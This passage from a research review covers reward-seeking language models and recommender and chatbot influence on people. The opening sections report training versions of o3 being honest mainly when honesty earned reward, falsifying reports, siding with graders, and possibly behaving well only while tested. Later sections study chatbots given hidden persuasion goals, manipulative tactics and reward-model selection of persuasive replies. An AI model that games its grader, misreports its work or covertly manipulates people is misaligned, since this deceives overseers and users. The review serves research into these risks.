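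|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty earned reward, and mostly dishonest otherwise. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was weaker and less certain in some evaluations. The models tested were unfinished versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released.

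Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The monitor did not measure whether the model acted on this awareness.

When users' ratings supply the reward, the users are the grader, so pleasing the grader can mean manipulating people, which is not the case with an automated code grader. A reward-seeking model would try to work out what each user approves of, and when it recognised a safety test, it would try to please the tester instead. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score on such a test would then not distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only while being graded. The small chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did not need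 to recognise safety tests to pass them, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The same method might measure sycophancy directly. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a member of the team agreed that it could, but said they had not explored such uses much. It may need more work first. The team tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the company's leadership and one the user. The results were consistently correct for the first two, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's training, not the measurement.

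## Experiments on the feeds of real platforms

The simulated recommenders in earlier sections changed their users partly because the simulations' designers had made the users changeable. Experiments on real feeds can measure how much people change when only the selection or order of posts changes. Their results seem to conflict. Rearranging some posts on X for a week altered how people felt about the opposing party, while three months without Facebook's ranking algorithm had no significant effect on the attitudes researchers measured.

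Some of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one:

- *Selection affects people.* Changing which posts they see changes what they feel, think or do.
- *Ranking by engagement affects people in a particular direction.* It might, for example, make them more hostile than a neutral order would.
- *A system has learned to bring about a target response.* It picks certain posts because they move people towards that response.

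Randomly assigning people to different feeds is enough to test whether the selection of posts affects them. To measure the effect of engagement ranking, researchers should compare feeds that differ in that objective and in as little else as possible. Showing that a system has learned to change opinions also requires evidence of why it selected the posts, because a feed optimised for clicks may change opinions as a by-product.

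### Hiding emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from people's feeds to see whether this changed what those people posted. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user.

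Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Without these controls, a shorter feed could have explained the results. The control feeds were close to a neutral environment, although Facebook's algorithm had still ranked the remaining posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points or 0.02 standard deviations, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, and the fall in negative words was also 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts cost about one positive word for every five people. (The paper gives the smallest of its four effects as 0.001 standard deviations, but its own test statistic implies about 0.01.)

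The experiment supports the claim that selection affects people, at least in what they write. It did not test engagement ranking, because the researchers decided which posts to hide. Word counts are also an uncertain measure of mood.

Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part, and the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the US rules that contain these principles.

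### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a group of experiments with consenting users. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual feed for three months with a reverse-chronological one, which puts the newest posts first.

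This led people to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it did not significantly change their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other party, often measured relative to warmth towards one's own.

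The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast episode with Guess, also covers companion experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. Neither change affected political attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so they rule out large effects of these two changes on individuals.

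These results do not establish that Facebook's ordinary algorithm is harmless, partly because the algorithm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the control group therefore saw a feed with unusually strong measures against misinformation. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period overlapping with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and much of that difference may have come from the emergency measures. This objection applies most directly to the findings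 about misinformation, and it does not show that attitudes would have changed under the usual algorithm.

Facebook's ranking has changed so much that the feed used in the 2020 experiments no longer exists. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. In 2025, Meta ended the policy behind this fall, and reactions to news increased again.

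Another limitation is that the participants had already been using the algorithm. If it had shaped their views or their choice of accounts to follow, switching it off for three months might not have undone that.

### Switching the algorithm on

An experiment on X tested both directions. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they had been using:

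| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

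Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect in every row except the last. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect in any row, and a small sample does not explain this, since three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment.

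Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to compare what several hundred participants would see on each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts on the chronological feed and 11% on the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32% and 33%.

People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from these accounts would keep appearing if they later returned to the chronological feed. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect, in this experiment and on Facebook. A chronological feed is also a less neutral baseline than it seems, because the algorithm may have influenced which accounts a person follows.

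The asymmetry could also be explained by differences between the users before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed may, perhaps, have cared more about controlling what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

The experiment is good evidence that X's selection of posts changed people's opinions, but weaker evidence about engagement ranking in general. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, so the algorithm favoured popular content. But what is popular depends on who uses the platform, and an owner can adjust the ranking for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter, as X was then called, already prioritised right-wing content when it introduced its algorithm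 in 2016, under different owners. The current owner's preferences are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ranking for engagement might still move people in another direction on a platform with different users.

### Moving particular posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content in people's X feeds and left the rest alone. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who regularly saw political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and about one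 post in ten did.

After three days with the normal feed, the extension began to change what some participants saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23%. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

A week later, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (0.2 to 4.8). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, summarises this as a two-point shift,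 with no detectable difference between the parties.

Both intervals come close to zero, but the results are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. This may be chance, or the inserted posts may have had more impact than the posts people would have seen anyway.

While scrolling, people also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when the extension hid hostile posts, and about 5 points more when it added them. These differences did not appear in the survey afterwards. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. Ranking can therefore affect people without their noticing, even when they know they are in an experiment.

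In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives meant to improve relations between political groups or inform people better. One alternative moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down posts containing insults and moral outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources.

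Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The two alternatives described above had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Seven of the ten main outcomes, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news, did not change significantly. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

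These rankings are also selectors, and lower polarisation is one of their target responses. Many people would welcome that aim, but a platform that adopted such a ranking without telling its users would be covertly changing their political feelings.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Emotional posts hidden | 1 week | 0.02 SD fewer words expressing the hidden emotion |
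| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarisation |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change in attitudes |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 1 week | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
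| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.027 SD lower |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.027 SD would take them to the 51st. Piccardi and colleagues give their results in degrees, but the width of their confidence intervals implies that both effects were below 0.2 SD. The two studies' degrees are not fully comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between warmth towards each party.

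What the researchers changed explains the pattern better than how long the experiments lasted, since a week was enough to change feelings on X and three months was not enough on Facebook. Showing posts in chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people more political content but less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues instead picked out the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility.

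The results also depend on which outcome is measured. X's algorithm shifted opinions about current events but not party loyalty or affective polarisation, which Gauthier and colleagues think are harder to change in a short time. Earlier exposure to the algorithm may explain the rest of the difference. Testing this on Facebook would require switching the algorithm on for people used to a chronological feed.

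All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people and left everyone else's alone. If a whole platform changed its ranking, users would also influence one another, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their rankings. They may well be right, but their design cannot test it. All the experiments except the 2012 study also relied on people's own reports of their attitudes.

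### Engagement and stated preferences

An audit of Twitter comes closer to isolating the effect of engagement ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. Around that time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet. Users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

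| Tweets chosen by the algorithm, compared with the newest | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 SD |

These differences describe reactions to individual tweets, so they can't be compared directly with the attitude shifts in the previous table. They show that Twitter's ranking favoured angrier and more partisan material than people would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. Users slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, but not the political ones.

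To test ranking by stated preferences, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see each one, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. Favouring the less hostile of equally wanted tweets largely avoided this problem. The test was limited because it could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked.

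This is the best evidence here that engagement ranking pushes in a particular direction, but it covers what people see and how they feel immediately afterwards, not lasting attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that although political posts got more engagement than other posts, hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. So X's own ranking did not hold people's attention longest, at least on desktop computers. Holding people's attention does not seem to require as much hostility as X's feed contained.

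### When the recommender learns from the experiment

A feed experiment can also measure the wrong thing, because the recommender reacts to the participants' behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

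The study suggests that the increase came from the recommender rather than from telling people to go to bed. As an earlier section described, the recommender learned from the experiment that users liked celebrity content, which it had rarely shown them. Some of the increase during the campaign may reflect the appeal of the celebrity videos, but the increase that continued after the campaign ended points to learning by the recommender.

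The measured effect in such an experiment therefore has two parts:

measured effect = people's response to the new content + the recommender's response to people's new behaviour

A platform deciding whether to adopt a change needs the total, since users will experience both parts. Someone studying how content affects people needs to isolate the first part. The problem may extend to experiments with browser extensions, which rearrange posts after the platform has chosen them, because the platform can still record what participants click and adjust what it sends next. Over the six months of Stray and colleagues' experiment, this could have made the treated group's incoming posts quite different from the control group's.

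The treatment may also affect the control group. A recommender learns from many users at once, so what it learns from the treated group can change the control group's feeds and make the measured difference too small. A platform could avoid both problems by freezing the recommender during the test or by training a separate copy for each group, but outside researchers can't do either.

### Evidence that a feed has learned a target

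At least some of these feeds have learned to bring about a target response, if that response is engagement. Platforms train their algorithms to predict engagement, and people used Facebook, Instagram and X more with the algorithm than without it.

None of the experiments provides such evidence for political opinions. X's algorithm made some people's attitudes more conservative, but it might have picked the same posts for people whose attitudes could never change. In that case, it would not be exploiting its ability to change users, by Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. In the browser extension experiments, the researchers set the aim, and their software assessed posts without learning which ones changed a participant's mind.

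To test for such learning, researchers would need to know what the platform's system predicts, what it is rewarded for and which other posts it could have shown. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that experiments on platform features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Browser extensions let researchers reorder posts without that collaboration, but they reveal only the posts the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues had to take hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they could not see what else X had available.

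## Chatbots given a hidden goal and tested on people

Outside researchers rarely know what objective a platform's feed is optimised for. With a chatbot, they can set the objective themselves in instructions hidden from users, then measure how users' opinions change. Sycophantic chatbots learn their objective from users' ratings, but in most of the experiments below, researchers stated it in the chatbot's instructions.

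*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model the company released in 2025. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investing and health. On policy and investing, a chatbot given a covert goal changed more people's minds than one-sided information cards did, even when its instructions forbade deception. On health it did no better than the cards, and did worse on one measure.

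### A covert goal without lies

Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, for example between opposing and supporting a policy. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

- *Cards.* They read short static cards that favoured one side.
- *Goal only.* They exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
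- *Goal and tactics.* They talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

The goal-only condition is a direct test of steering without lies, as far as the model followed its instructions.

Afterwards, participants stated their position again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment. In the investing experiments, they could stake an extra bonus on the split they had chosen between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

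A belief counted as flipped if the person started on the side of the scale opposite the goal and crossed the midpoint. For people who were neutral or already leaned towards the goal, the belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it.

The study reports *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the investing experiments, 314 people in the goal-only condition switched to favouring the promoted fund and 190 did not, which gives odds of 1.65. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.05. The table shows the percentages, with odds ratios relative to the cards in brackets:

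| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Investing: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Investing: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Investing: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
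| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The chatbot changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money. Neither the increase in donations nor the differences in paying for a supplement were statistically significant. The increase in staked bonuses was significant, but people staked the bonus on whatever split they had chosen, so some may have felt more confident after a discussion without having moved towards the promoted fund.

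The large effects in the investing experiments may not be entirely due to manipulation. The researchers suggest that talking to the chatbot let people engage more deeply with the technical details than reading cards did.

### Compared with one-sided cards

The cards also presented selected content, such as the three arguments for the promoted fund and three against the other one that participants saw in the investing experiments. The study therefore compares the chatbot's effect with that of one-sided static information, not with that of a neutral source. An odds ratio of 1 means that the chatbot influenced people as much as the cards did, and the cards may have had a considerable effect.

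This matters most for the health result. The odds ratio of 0.73 is statistically significant, but it doesn't mean the chatbot pushed people away from its goal. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The chatbot was also unusually poor on this topic. People in the goal-only condition rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 on investing and 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers think safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

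The format also differed, so some of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come from conversation itself. In separate experiments with British participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. A chatbot with no goal would have been a better baseline. The DeepMind researchers included one in simulated conversations, instructing it to help the user decide, but they used it only to count manipulative tactics.

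*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared how chatbots with hidden incentives and a neutral chatbot affected people's financial and emotional decisions. People who used the manipulative chatbots rated the secretly promoted options 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people who used the neutral one, and the best options 0.54 to 0.84 lower. According to a summary in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), the neutral chatbot gave unbiased advice that benefited the user. People who used it became more likely to pick the best option, so the differences in ratings include the neutral chatbot's help as well as the manipulative chatbots' harm.

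### Propensity and efficacy

The DeepMind researchers distinguish *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. They tracked eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the policy experiments, another language model checked each of Gemini's replies for these tactics.

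Chatbots instructed to use the tactics used at least one in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for chatbots given only a covert goal. A goal alone was therefore enough to produce some manipulative language, so the goal-only condition was not entirely free of it.

The tactics do not seem to have caused most of the persuasion, because the chatbot with tactics did not consistently outperform the other. On policy, the two did not differ significantly on any outcome. On investing, the chatbot with tactics strengthened more beliefs but was not significantly better at reversing them or getting people to stake money. On health, it did better on both measures of belief. However, the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so something else in the instructions may explain the difference on health.

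People moved less towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

The counts are also imprecise. The checking model was 95% accurate on clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Such errors would hide part of any real link between tactics and persuasion. Even so, a developer who monitored only for manipulative language would have had little warning about the goal-only chatbot, because over 90% of its replies contained none of the tactics, yet it changed opinions on policy about as much as the other chatbot did.

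The study also found large differences between countries in how often people changed their minds or acted. Indian participants, for example, were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, although fewer strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they do not isolate how much of the difference was due to the chatbot.

### A model that predicts what will persuade

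Gemini could use only what it had already learned about persuasion, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a system that learned from people's responses. Their experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued for it.

The learned part was a *reward model*, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

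1. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much a person's opinion would change.
2. In a new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn.
3. The reward model scored the candidates, and the software sent only the best one.

This is almost exactly the selector from the first section. The candidate replies are the pool, the reward model is the user model, and agreement with the statement is the target response. The baseline is the same chatbot without the selection step.

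Here is how many points each change added on the 100-point scale. A typical conversation in the experiments moved people by about 9 points in total.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Reward model, on open models with basic chat training | +2.3 |
| Reward model, on companies' finished models | +0.6 |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
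| Personalisation | +0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | +3.5 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9. That made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need a leading model to run a persuasive chatbot.

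Selection added much less to finished models, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. This fits the formula from the first section, r × σ × m(n), in which the gain from selection is proportional to σ, the spread of the candidates' effects. Adding candidates would hardly make up for a smaller spread, since m(n) rises only from 1.63 with 12 candidates to 1.87 with 20. All the candidates also followed the same rhetorical strategy, so choosing among strategies as well might have worked better.

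The small effect of personalisation suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on a detailed psychological profile of each person. The reward model mostly learned what persuades people in general. But the personal data came from a questionnaire about things such as age, politics and the person's reasons for their view. A platform could infer much more from years of behaviour. Even the chatbots without a profile could adapt to what people wrote during the conversation.

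### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Instructing chatbots to use evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories, make moral appeals or ask people about their views first. In an experiment with 304 people, Wu and colleagues similarly found that detailed answers changed beliefs most, especially when the tone was moderately confident.

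The chatbots were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across the 2025 experiments, automated fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for open models. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use evidence lowered its share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, which shifted people's views by 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

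The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the other conditions too, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive than expected from the total number of claims they made. So a chatbot hardly needs false claims to persuade people, but a developer who trains it only to persuade will probably get more of them anyway.

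### Against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, pitted leading models against people with a record of persuading others. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further AI moved it:

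| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the average AI result.

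AI's advantage came largely from writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The software also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so they may have been slower than in real life. People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

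Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

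However, changing attitudes and changing behaviour may take different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots got people to sign real petitions and donate money, but there was no evidence that the approaches that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Providing information changed attitudes without clearly driving action. This is another reason not to use the belief results in the Gemini study to predict what people will do.

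### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people were paid to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. A chatbot can also raise a topic itself. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people noticed at once. Could a subtler chatbot do this without being noticed?

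In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of the voters to a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. This version was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, "briefly, and only when it fits organically". The other voters kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

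| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test, and the 1-point change in support was not significant. These percentages count people who moved to the chatbot's side of a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared with points on the 100-point scales above.

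This result is compatible with AI's success against expert debaters. The debating experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation is under way. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have such a conversation:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The covert instructions increased the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those reached. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added suggested questions and economic news stories to create more chances to raise it. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

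Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of two in a roughly tenfold difference, since 0.36 is still about five times 0.07. Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, so a few more passing remarks apparently made no difference.

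The timing of the questions also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered them immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 lasted. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

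### Whether hiding makes influence stronger

The open chatbot changed people's views ten times as much as the covert one, even though people rated the open one as far more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. People often fear hidden influence because they can't resist what they don't notice, and this result is strong evidence against a simple version of that view. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. If it is, a definition of manipulation would include the weaker of these two influences and leave out the stronger.

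But the experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding the chatbot's goal, because the covert chatbot also said less about the topic, raised it in conversations about something else, and often did so weeks before the survey. A trial that Velez and colleagues ran before the main treatment separates some of these factors. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, with 0.10 remaining three weeks later. This is five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income. The chatbot again did not announce its aim, and the main difference was that everyone discussed the topic.

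The same opportunity arises outside experiments when shoppers ask a chatbot for recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. With sponsored placement in search results, 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted those books. Most people didn't detect any steering, and when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected the promotion.

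Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, so the chatbot's persuasiveness did not depend on hiding the sponsorship. Hiding it was also easy, because people had asked for book recommendations. A political campaign run through a general-purpose assistant would be harder to hide. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic which found that about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If an assistant brought politics into many of the other conversations, users would soon notice.

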